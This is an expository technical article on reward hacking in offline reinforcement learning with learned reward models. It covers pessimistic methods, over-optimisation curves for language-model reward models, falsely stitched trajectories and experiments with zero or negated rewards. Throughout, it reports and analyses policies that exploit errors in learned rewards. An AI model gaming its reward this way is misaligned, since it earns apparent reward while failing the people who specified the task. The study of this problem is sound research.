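# Reward hacking in offline reinforcement learning with learned rewards, and data selection as a defence

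## Learning a policy from recorded data and a learned reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. The agent usually acts in an environment, receives a reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns how to behave only from a fixed set of records of what a person, a controller or an earlier program did. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this is useful because letting a half-trained agent act is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or medicine, whereas logs of past behaviour often already exist.

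Many of those logs contain rewards for only a small part of the data, or none at all. A common remedy is to fit a model, called a learned reward, to the few labelled records and use it to fill in the rest. The offline learner treats these predicted rewards as real, so it can learn behaviour that exploits the model's errors.

### States, actions and returns

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $T(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1$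 and so on, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 100.

A second way of writing the return turns out to be more useful when the reward is in doubt. The occupancy of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair,

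$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to one. The return is then the average reward under the occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. So $r$ matters only at the pairs that the policy visits. Now put a learned reward $\hat r$ in place of the true reward $r$, and call the difference $\hat r - r$ at a given pair the reward error. The return of a policy shifts by

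$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big].$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a model that overestimates by 0.05 on average along a policy's path inflates that policy's return by 5.

The fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ consists of transitions $(s,a,s')$, with a reward attached where one exists. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the actions, even if that was a mixture of several people and programs that nobody can now reconstruct. Coverage is how well $\mathcal{D}$ contains the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions the learned policy visits and those in $\mathcal{D}$. Some shift is unavoidable, since a policy must act differently from the recorded behaviour to improve on it.

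### Why untried actions look better than they are

Most offline methods work through a Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, adjusts an estimate $Q$ until it agrees with itself one step ahead, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

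The maximum causes the problem because it runs over every action available in $s'$, including actions that nobody ever took there. For those actions, $Q$ is a neural network's extrapolation, which overestimates some values and underestimates others, and the maximum selects the overestimates.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows that the same thing happens in a problem with one state and one decision. To put numbers on its example, suppose there are eleven actions, and each reward carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Action A has a true average reward of 0.5 and appears in the data 100 times, so its sample average has a standard error of 0.1. The other ten actions have a true average of 0 and appear once each. All eleven estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten single draws averages about 1.54, and at least one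 of the ten exceeds the estimate for A about 97 times in 100. A learner that picks the highest estimate will therefore nearly always choose an action whose true average reward is 0, while expecting about 1.5.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that online learning corrects such errors because the agent tries the overrated action and observes what it is worth. An offline agent can't try the action, so the error remains. It also spreads, because the inflated value at $s'$ enters the target for the state before it, and that state's value then enters the target for the one before that. With $\gamma=0.99$, an excess of 1 still adds about 0.9 to the value ten steps earlier, provided the policy's preferred route leads to $s'$.

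A separate difficulty appears when the finished policy runs. Levine and colleagues illustrate it with an older result on imitation, in which the learner even receives the best action for every recorded state. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$, compared with $H\epsilon$ if it can collect fresh data with its own policy. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 against 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The extra factor of $H$ arises because one mistake can carry the policy into unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

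### Why rewards are missing

In robotics, the log typically holds camera images and joint positions, and a person has to judge from these whether the task succeeded. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to learn to cut an onion. The data may include a few attempts made under human remote control, with rewards assigned by hand, and a large amount of footage of the robot picking up onions or cutting carrots, which has no rewards for cutting onions.

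Medical records have a different gap. They contain states (symptoms and test results) and actions (the interventions the physician chose), but no number for how good each decision was. Supplying one means deciding how to weigh, for example, a drug's side effects against a later relapse. In drug discovery the criterion may be clear enough, but applying it is expensive. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, note that generative models can propose large sets of candidates, each of which needs costly simulation or an experiment to validate. They place language-model training in the same class. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of adjusting a language model to people's judgements, the model can produce any number of candidate responses, but each must be judged by a human or some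 separate source of feedback.

### From a few labels to a labelled dataset

The pipeline for dealing with this shortage is much the same across the literature. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* for a simulated robot arm that learns from camera images. Its general form is as follows.

1. A person, an experiment or a simulator supplies rewards for a small part of the records. This gives a labelled set $\mathcal{D}_L$ and leaves a large unlabelled set $\mathcal{D}_U$.
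2. A reward model $\hat r$ learns from $\mathcal{D}_L$ to predict the reward of a state, or of a state and action.
3. The model goes through $\mathcal{D}_U$ and attaches its prediction to each transition. A label that comes from a model in this way, and not from a person or the environment, is a pseudo-label.
4. An offline learning algorithm, the backbone, trains a policy on both sets together.

Annotated episodes can be a very small fraction of the data. Konyushkova and colleagues had about 8,000 episodes for each of four tasks, and with step-by-step annotation they trained the reward model on only 16 to 47 annotated episodes per task. They also trained the policy on data that included episodes the reward model had not seen, so that it would not just memorise its training labels. From step 4 on, measured and guessed rewards look the same in the data unless the designer records which is which.

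Where the labels are reward values, fitting the model is ordinary regression. Zhang and colleagues use the linear version, in which a known vector of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each pair and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The weights $\theta$ minimise

$$\sum_{(s,a,r)\in\mathcal{D}_L}\big(\phi(s,a)^\top\theta-r\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The second term, which makes this ridge regression, pulls the weights towards zero when there are few labels. With a single feature that always equals 1 and $\lambda=1$, one label with reward 1 gives a prediction of 0.5, and nine such labels give 0.9. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, with the same squared error. If the reward only marks success or failure, as on the robot arm, the problem becomes classification. The model then outputs a probability of success $\hat r(s)$, and the loss at each step is the cross-entropy,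 $-r\log\hat r(s)-(1-r)\log(1-\hat r(s))$.

People often find it easier to compare two pieces of behaviour than to put a number on either. Preference-based methods therefore show a person two trajectory segments of equal length, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, and record $y=1$ if the person prefers $\sigma_1$ and $y=0$ otherwise. The Bradley-Terry model connects such choices to rewards. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, use it in the standard form:

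$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_0)=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}$$

The reward model then minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the recorded choices,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma_0,\sigma_1,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_L}\big[\,y\log P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_0)+(1-y)\log P(\sigma_0\succ\sigma_1)\big].$$

If the model's rewards sum to 3 over $\sigma_1$ and to 2 over $\sigma_0$, it predicts a preference for $\sigma_1$ with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person agrees and 1.31 if not. Comparisons carry less information than reward values do. Adding the same constant to $\hat r$ at every step changes no probability, so comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Each label also constrains only the totals over two segments, so the model has to divide those totals among individual steps. Labels can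 also be scarce, and Liu and colleagues remark that a real application may have fewer than a hundred.

A trained reward model can also produce pseudo-labels for preferences. It predicts which of two unlabelled segments a person would prefer, and the segment with a probability above one half is labelled as preferred. LEASE trains the reward model further on these pseudo-labels, so an early error can affect every reward the model later assigns.

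### Four offline learners

The backbones that recur in this literature all respond to the overestimation of untried actions, by restraining either the values or the policy.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL; Kumar et al.) adds a term to the Q-learning loss that pushes down the estimated values of all actions at each recorded state, with the strongest push on the highest values, and pushes up the values of the actions in the data. If the term has enough weight, the estimated value of the learned policy is no higher than its true value.

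*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates unrecorded actions. IQL estimates the value of each state with an asymmetric squared error. At a setting of 0.9, recorded actions that do better than the estimate get nine times the weight of those that do worse, which moves the estimate towards the value of the best recorded action. The policy then imitates recorded actions, favouring those whose value exceeds the estimate for their state.

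TD3+BC is the simplest of the four. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) changed the policy update of TD3, an existing online algorithm, so that the policy maximises $\lambda Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2$, where $a$ is the recorded action. The squared term is the behaviour cloning (BC), or imitation, term. It keeps the policy near the data, while a larger $\lambda$ lets the policy move further from the data towards actions with high estimated value. Their only other change was to normalise the states.

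Pessimistic value iteration, which Jin and colleagues proposed and analysed, subtracts a penalty from each value estimate that is large enough to cover the estimate's likely error. In the eleven-action example, a penalty of two standard errors lowers the estimate for action A by 0.2 and the estimate for each other action by 2. This reduces the chance that the learner picks a worthless action from about 97 per cent to about 10 per cent. The method is used mainly in proofs, and much of the theory on partly labelled data assumes that the learner uses it.

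These penalties and constraints address uncertainty about values and actions, but the loss still uses the reward in each record as given, whatever its source. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also lowers the learned reward where it is uncertain, and combines this with pessimistic value iteration.

### Benchmarks and scores

Most of the experiments use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of datasets for offline learning. Each task has a file of recorded transitions, typically a million steps, and a simulator for testing the finished policy. The best-known tasks involve three simulated walking bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the datasets for each differ in which policies produced the data. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from one whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay"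 contains everything that an agent recorded while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts.

Raw returns differ enormously between tasks, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

$$\text{normalised score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

Scores are normalized so that a policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still report results this way. Their reference returns for HalfCheetah are −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert, so a policy with a return of 6,000 scores about 51. Scores below 0 or above 100 are possible. The expert is a trained agent for the walking tasks but a hand-designed controller for some of the mazes, so a score of 80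 does not represent the same achievement in both.

D4RL datasets include the true rewards. Researchers who study missing rewards hide most of these from the learner but use them to score its policy, which is how they can detect exploitation of a learned reward. Small differences in score may be unreliable, however. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies from every offline algorithm they examined varied widely between test episodes and between evaluations near the end of training, while policies trained online did not show this variation.

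The other common test bed is Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or moving an object to a target position. Results are usually reported as the success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that published work had mixed two incompatible versions of the benchmark's reward functions. In the pick-and-place task, the older version gives a reward of up to about 1,200 per step and the newer one at most 10. When they trained one multi-task algorithm, PaCo, on the same ten tasks under each version, it succeeded 26.2 per cent of the time with the old rewards and 73.6 per cent with the new, so comparing two Meta-World results can be worthless unless both used the same version.

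## How a policy comes to exploit errors in a learned reward

Reward hacking means gaining learned reward through behaviour that earns no true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that fooled its reward model by positioning itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Training reaches the stage of over-optimisation when further optimisation raises the learned return while the true return falls. A policy can hack its reward without reaching that stage. If training raises the learned return by 10 and the true return by 2, most of the apparent gain is false but the policy has still improved.

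*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy's true return falls below that of a base policy. In offline learning, the natural base policy is the behaviour policy, because a learner with a lower true return would have done better to copy the data.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If every stochastic policy is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. A reward model fitted to a few hundred labels will almost never meet that condition when compared with the true reward, so nearly every learned reward is hackable. The practical question is whether training produces policies on which the two rankings disagree.

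Reward hacking can also result from a badly specified reward. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. The autonomous cars learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. More data would not fix this, because the designer chose the wrong quantity to reward. A learned reward can have errors even when its labels are sound, because there are too few of them, and more labels in the right places would then help.

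Errors in value estimates are a separate problem from errors in the learned reward. They arise even with the true rewards, and a wrong reward would mislead even a learner that knew the transition rule exactly and computed every Q-value without error. Researchers who have the true rewards can tell the two apart by using them to run the same backbone on the same records. If the policy recovers, the learned reward caused the failure. In ordinary training the two kinds of error mix, because an overrated reward raises the value estimates of earlier states, just as an overrated action does. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for offline learning from preferences, therefore treats unusually high variance in the value estimates as a sign that the reward may be too high, and lowers the discount factor for those records so that the doubtful values count less.

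### Learned gain, true gain and the difference between them

Write $\pi_b$ for the behaviour policy and $d^b$ for its occupancy. Applying the earlier formula for the gap between learned and true return to both $\pi$ and $\pi_b$, and subtracting one equation from the other, gives

$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_b)=\big[J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_{\hat r}(\pi_b)\big]-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^\pi(s,a)-d^b(s,a)\big)\big(\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big).$$

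A policy's true improvement over the data equals its improvement under the learned reward minus an error term, which Yu and colleagues call the reward bias. This term weights the model's error on each state-action pair by how much more or less often the policy visits that pair than the data does, so it is zero if the model overrates every pair by the same amount.

Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and 2 per cent of the recorded steps belong to an unusual manoeuvre with a true reward of 0.3, which the model predicts as 0.8. All other steps have a true reward of 0.5, which the model predicts correctly. The behaviour policy has a true return of 49.6 and a learned return of 50.6. A new policy that spends 60 per cent of its time on the manoeuvre has a learned return of 68, an apparent gain of 17.4. The error term is $(0.60-0.02)\times 0.5/0.01=29$, so the true gain is $17.4-29=-11.6$ and the new policy's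 true return is 38.

Optimisation tends to make the error term positive. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest learned return and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest true return. Then $J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\ge J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)$ and $J_r(\pi^*)\ge J_r(\hat\pi)$. Adding these and rearranging gives

$$J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi^*),$$

so the average reward error along the path of $\hat\pi$ is at least as large as along the path of the truly best policy. Now suppose that the model is right on average at every pair, and that its errors come only from chance in the labels. Neither $\pi^*$ nor $\pi_b$ depends on those chance errors, so the expected error along each of their paths is zero. The expected error term for $\hat\pi$ is therefore at least zero, and it is positive if the errors ever change which policy comes out on top.

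Unbiased errors therefore produce a biased result. Yu and colleagues make the same point less formally, arguing that the model has probably overestimated the reward of state-action pairs that appear more often under the policy than in the data. The argument fails if the model systematically underestimates the reward of unfamiliar pairs. Several defences rely on such underestimation, and even labelling every unlabelled record with zero reward has a somewhat similar effect.

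### How much selection inflates the winner

The effect grows with the number of options the learner chooses from. If ten options have the same true value and each label has random noise with standard deviation 0.5, the highest label is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, as in the eleven-action example, so the best-looking option is overrated by about $1.54\times0.5=0.77$. The overestimate rises to about 1.62 (3.24 standard deviations) with 1,000 options and about 2.4 with a million. The expected maximum of $n$ draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds a theory of reward optimisation on this growth rate.

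In a sequential task, the policy selects an action at every step. Suppose each state offers ten such actions and the choice doesn't affect later states. If the policy always takes the action with the highest learned reward, its reward is overestimated by 0.77 per step, which inflates its return by 77 at $\gamma=0.99$. If the behaviour policy picked its actions without regard to these labels, its average error is near zero.

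This learner is badly disappointed but has lost nothing, because all the options were equally good. Nor does noise have to make things worse when the options differ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. Of any margin by which an option's learned reward exceeds the average, a fraction

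$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

is real. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise one of 0.5, the fraction is 0.8, and an option that looks 2 better than average is on average 1.6 better. Selecting harder still raises the true reward, though by less than the learned reward suggests.

The true reward falls only if the model's errors are larger for some options than for others. In a simple example, 99 per cent of options are familiar, with true values distributed normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model scores them exactly. The other 1 per cent resemble nothing in the labelled data. Each has a true value of $-1$, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. A learner that picks the highest score among $n$ options gets an average true value of about 1.5 when $n=10$ and 2.1 when $n=100$. At $n=1{,}000$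 the average drops to about 1, because more than half the time the chosen option is an unfamiliar one with a large positive error. At $n=10{,}000$ the chosen option is almost always unfamiliar, with a true value of $-1$ and a score of about 6.5.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022 and later

Gao and colleagues measured such a rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters take the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses, most of which went to training smaller reward models. They then optimised against a smaller model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the distance $d$ that the policy had moved as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a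 standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance.

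Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

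*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$, a question the 2022 study had left open. In their model, the gain grows at most as the square root of the smaller of $\log M$ and the permitted KL divergence. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak true reward. This 500-fold increase in $M$ raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent. A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well in several of the tests,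 so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

The language models in these experiments could produce new responses and have the reward model score them. In the offline pipeline, the reward model scores only recorded transitions. The policy can therefore exploit the errors in those labels and whatever the Q-function extrapolates from them, but it can't search for new inputs on which the reward model fails. This removes some of the danger, though the policy can still concentrate on the few records with the most inflated labels, as the error identity describes.

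### Why a good fit on the labelled data is no protection

A designer would normally check a reward model by measuring its average error on labelled records held back from training. In the example of the odd manoeuvre, that average is only 0.01, because the model is wrong by 0.5 on 2 per cent of the steps. Along the new policy's path the average error is 0.30, because the policy performs the manoeuvre thirty times as often as it appears in the data. In general, the average error along a policy's path can be as large as the average absolute error in the data multiplied by the largest ratio $d^\pi/d^b$. If the policy goes somewhere the data don't cover, the ratio is infinite and the check puts no limit on the error along the policy's path.

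The labelled records may also be unrepresentative of the unlabelled ones. When the labels come from a few good demonstrations and the unlabelled data covers many kinds of behaviour, testing the reward model on held-out demonstrations doesn't measure its error on most of the records it will label.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that shows how fit and distance combine. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between learned and true reward on the data, $\sigma_{\hat r}$ and $\sigma_r$ their standard deviations there, and $\Delta_{\hat r}$ and $\Delta_r$ the policy's gains in average reward per step over the behaviour policy. Then

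$$\frac{\Delta_r}{\sigma_r}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta_{\hat r}}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\!\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}-1\right].$$

For a policy that has moved as far as the one in the example, $\chi^2$ is about 17. The bound then guarantees true improvement only if the policy raises the average learned reward by more than 1.8 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.9, or about 0.6 when it is 0.99.

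The same researchers trained policies without any restraint in five environments, including the traffic simulator and a simulator of insulin treatment. In every environment, the learned or hand-written reward was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the optimised policy earned less true reward than the base policy. In the insulin task, the true return fell from about −73,000 to −599,000. Most of the rewards were hand-written and the policies were trained online, so the results support the mechanism but don't indicate how large the losses would be offline.

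*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that reward models which correctly predicted more than 99 per cent of held-out preferences still sometimes failed to produce good policies. Language-model developers face a version of this problem. They usually test a reward model on benchmark pairs, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on these pairs may be misleading if the policy's outputs look different.

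### Stitching through an overrated step

Offline learners can do better than any single trajectory in their data by joining the beginning of one to the end of another. This is called stitching, and it is a large part of Q-learning's advantage over plain imitation. If one trajectory follows a good route from the door to the table and another follows a good route from the table to the window, the learner can go from the door to the window even though no trajectory in the data covers the whole route.

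With a learned reward, the policy may also join fragments of trajectories that don't belong together. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. An agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$, passes through $s_3$ or $s_4$, and ends in $s_5$ or $s_6$. The data contain four trajectories: $s_1s_3s_5$, $s_1s_4s_6$, $s_2s_4s_5$ and $s_2s_4s_6$. The best route from $s_1$ is $s_1s_3s_5$. The step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ has a true reward of 2, but the reward model, trained on comparisons between whole trajectories, estimates it at 3.

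Suppose the route through $s_3$ is worth 2.5 in total and the step from $s_1$ to $s_4$ is worth nothing. The stitched route $s_1s_4s_5$ is actually worth 2 but appears to be worth 3, so a Q-learner goes to $s_4$ and loses 0.5. The comparisons don't reveal the error. The overrated step, from $s_4$ to $s_5$, occurs only in $s_2s_4s_5$, which people already preferred in both of its comparisons, so raising the step's value from 2 to 3 leaves every predicted preference correct. Penalties on untried actions don't help either, because each step of the stitched route is in the data.

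A Decision Transformer would choose correctly here. This neural network learns to reproduce recorded actions, given the recent states and the return that the trajectory went on to collect. When it is used, it is given a high target return. Its training data contain only two trajectories from $s_1$, namely $s_1s_3s_5$ and $s_1s_4s_6$, and the first has the higher return, so it goes to $s_3$. It chooses correctly because it is poor at stitching, which means combining parts of different trajectories. This is a disadvantage when the rewards are correct.

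Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, tries to combine the benefits of imitation and of maximising Q-values. Its policy is a Decision Transformer whose loss is the imitation error minus a multiple of the Q-value. The multiple starts at zero and rises steadily during training, so the policy first learns to follow good recorded trajectories and only later departs from them towards actions with high Q-values. DTR also trains several reward models, normalises each model's output and then averages the results. Normalising makes the small differences between predicted rewards easier for the policy to learn from, and normalising before averaging inflates individual errors less than normalising afterwards.

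DTR was tested with preferences collected from crowd workers, on nine D4RL walking datasets and six from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand. The closest competitor also adds Q-values to a transformer policy, but lacks DTR's rising schedule and method of normalising rewards. It appears as "transformer with Q-values" in the table, which gives average normalised scores.

| Method, trained on learned rewards | Walking | Adroit |
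|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Transformer with Q-values | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

On the walking tasks, the plain Decision Transformer does worse than IQL, so giving up most stitching evidently hurts performance there more than the overrated steps do. On Adroit, the Decision Transformer does better than IQL. DTR has the best average on both sets of tasks, and on the walking tasks it also beats the strongest earlier method, FTB (77.4), which generates improved trajectories with a diffusion model.

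Almost half of DTR's total advantage over IQL on the walking tasks comes from one dataset, Hopper-medium, where DTR scores 90.7 and IQL scores 50.8. The IQL scores for these tasks also come from another group's benchmark. DTR's walking average falls to 79.6 without the rising schedule and to 80.3 without the reward normalisation. When Tu and colleagues substituted the true rewards, the normalisation lowered performance markedly, so it appears to help only by compensating for a weak reward model. None of these tests measures how often a policy follows a falsely stitched route. We would expect scores like these if DTR prevented that, but more stable training could also explain them.

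*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists two recent responses to reward over-optimisation in offline preference learning, DTR and STAR. STAR regularises the margin by which the reward model separates preferred from rejected behaviour.

### Poor choices that look good, and good choices that look poor

The damage described so far comes from overestimated rewards. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) calls this Type I reward hacking, where a poor choice with little data looks good by chance and the policy adopts it. The paper distinguishes it from Type II, where a good choice with little data looks poor by chance and the policy abandons it. Type II is hardly hacking in the everyday sense, since the policy exploits nothing, but the error identity includes both. The policy visits a pair more often than it appears in the data when the reward error is positive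 (Type I), and less often when the error is negative (Type II). The product of the frequency difference and the reward error is positive in both cases, so both types reduce the true gain.

Rashidinejad and Tian study language models that start from an initial model and learn from a fixed set of comparisons, which may come from other models. Their examples have only three choices. In the Type I example, most of the data concern the best choice, and a poor choice hardly appears. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person comparing two options whose rewards differ by 1 prefers the worse one 27 per cent of the time, so a single comparison can easily favour the poor choice. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this is enough to mislead several standard methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When rewards lie between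 0 and 1, the resulting policy falls short of the best available one by more than 0.15 with a probability of at least about 10 per cent.

In the Type II example, the initial model is already the best available policy, but the comparisons contain little information about the choice it correctly favours. If that choice loses in the comparisons, training moves the model away from it. Performance falls by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least about 10 per cent.

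Most of these methods penalize the policy for moving away from the initial model, and the examples show why this isn't enough. In the Type I case, the initial model gives all three choices equal probability, including the one the data barely cover, so the penalty doesn't keep the policy near the data. In the Type II case, the initial model is right, but the penalty is too weak to stop training on the labels from moving the policy away from it.

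A learner that has only a dataset and no initial model can't make a good starting policy worse, but it can still miss good behaviour that appears only once or twice in the data and that the reward model underrates. Pessimism is a natural answer to Type I reward hacking because it lowers the estimates for poorly covered choices. However, it doesn't raise estimates that are already too low, and it usually guarantees only that the learner will compete with the best policy the data cover well. Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy, POWER-DL, therefore combines a pessimistic objective with a second mechanism that reduces the influence of untrustworthy preference labels.

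## When wrong rewards do little harm

On several standard datasets, rewards that are wrong everywhere hardly affect offline learning. This is surprising, because a policy can exploit even small errors in a learned reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, most of them on rewards that were unrelated to the task or contradicted it. Many of these agents still did better than a policy that imitated the data.

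### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward, which is highest when the agent does the task badly. They ran five algorithms on the altered data: IQL, CQL, the Decision Transformer, and two explicitly pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI, which train a policy against the lowest value estimates that still roughly agree with the data. They scored the resulting policies in the simulator using the true reward. The table gives ATAC's normalised scores on some of the D4RL datasets.

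| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper-expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
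| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards gave better policies than the true one. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the body falls over, so in most of these datasets longer episodes also have higher scores. In Hopper-medium, the score is almost proportional to the episode's length. The recorded episodes last 457 steps on average, but ATAC's policy stayed up for 998 of a possible 1,000 steps when trained on negated rewards. It did so even though negation turns the true reward's bonus for each step upright into a penalty.

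Wrong rewards did more damage on the more varied medium-replay datasets, although ATAC still beat imitation there. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so their length does not indicate quality. Wrong rewards gave about the same score as imitation on HalfCheetah-medium, but a much lower one on HalfCheetah-medium-expert. The medium-expert result with negated rewards meets the stricter definition of reward hacking, because the behaviour policy itself scores 64.4.

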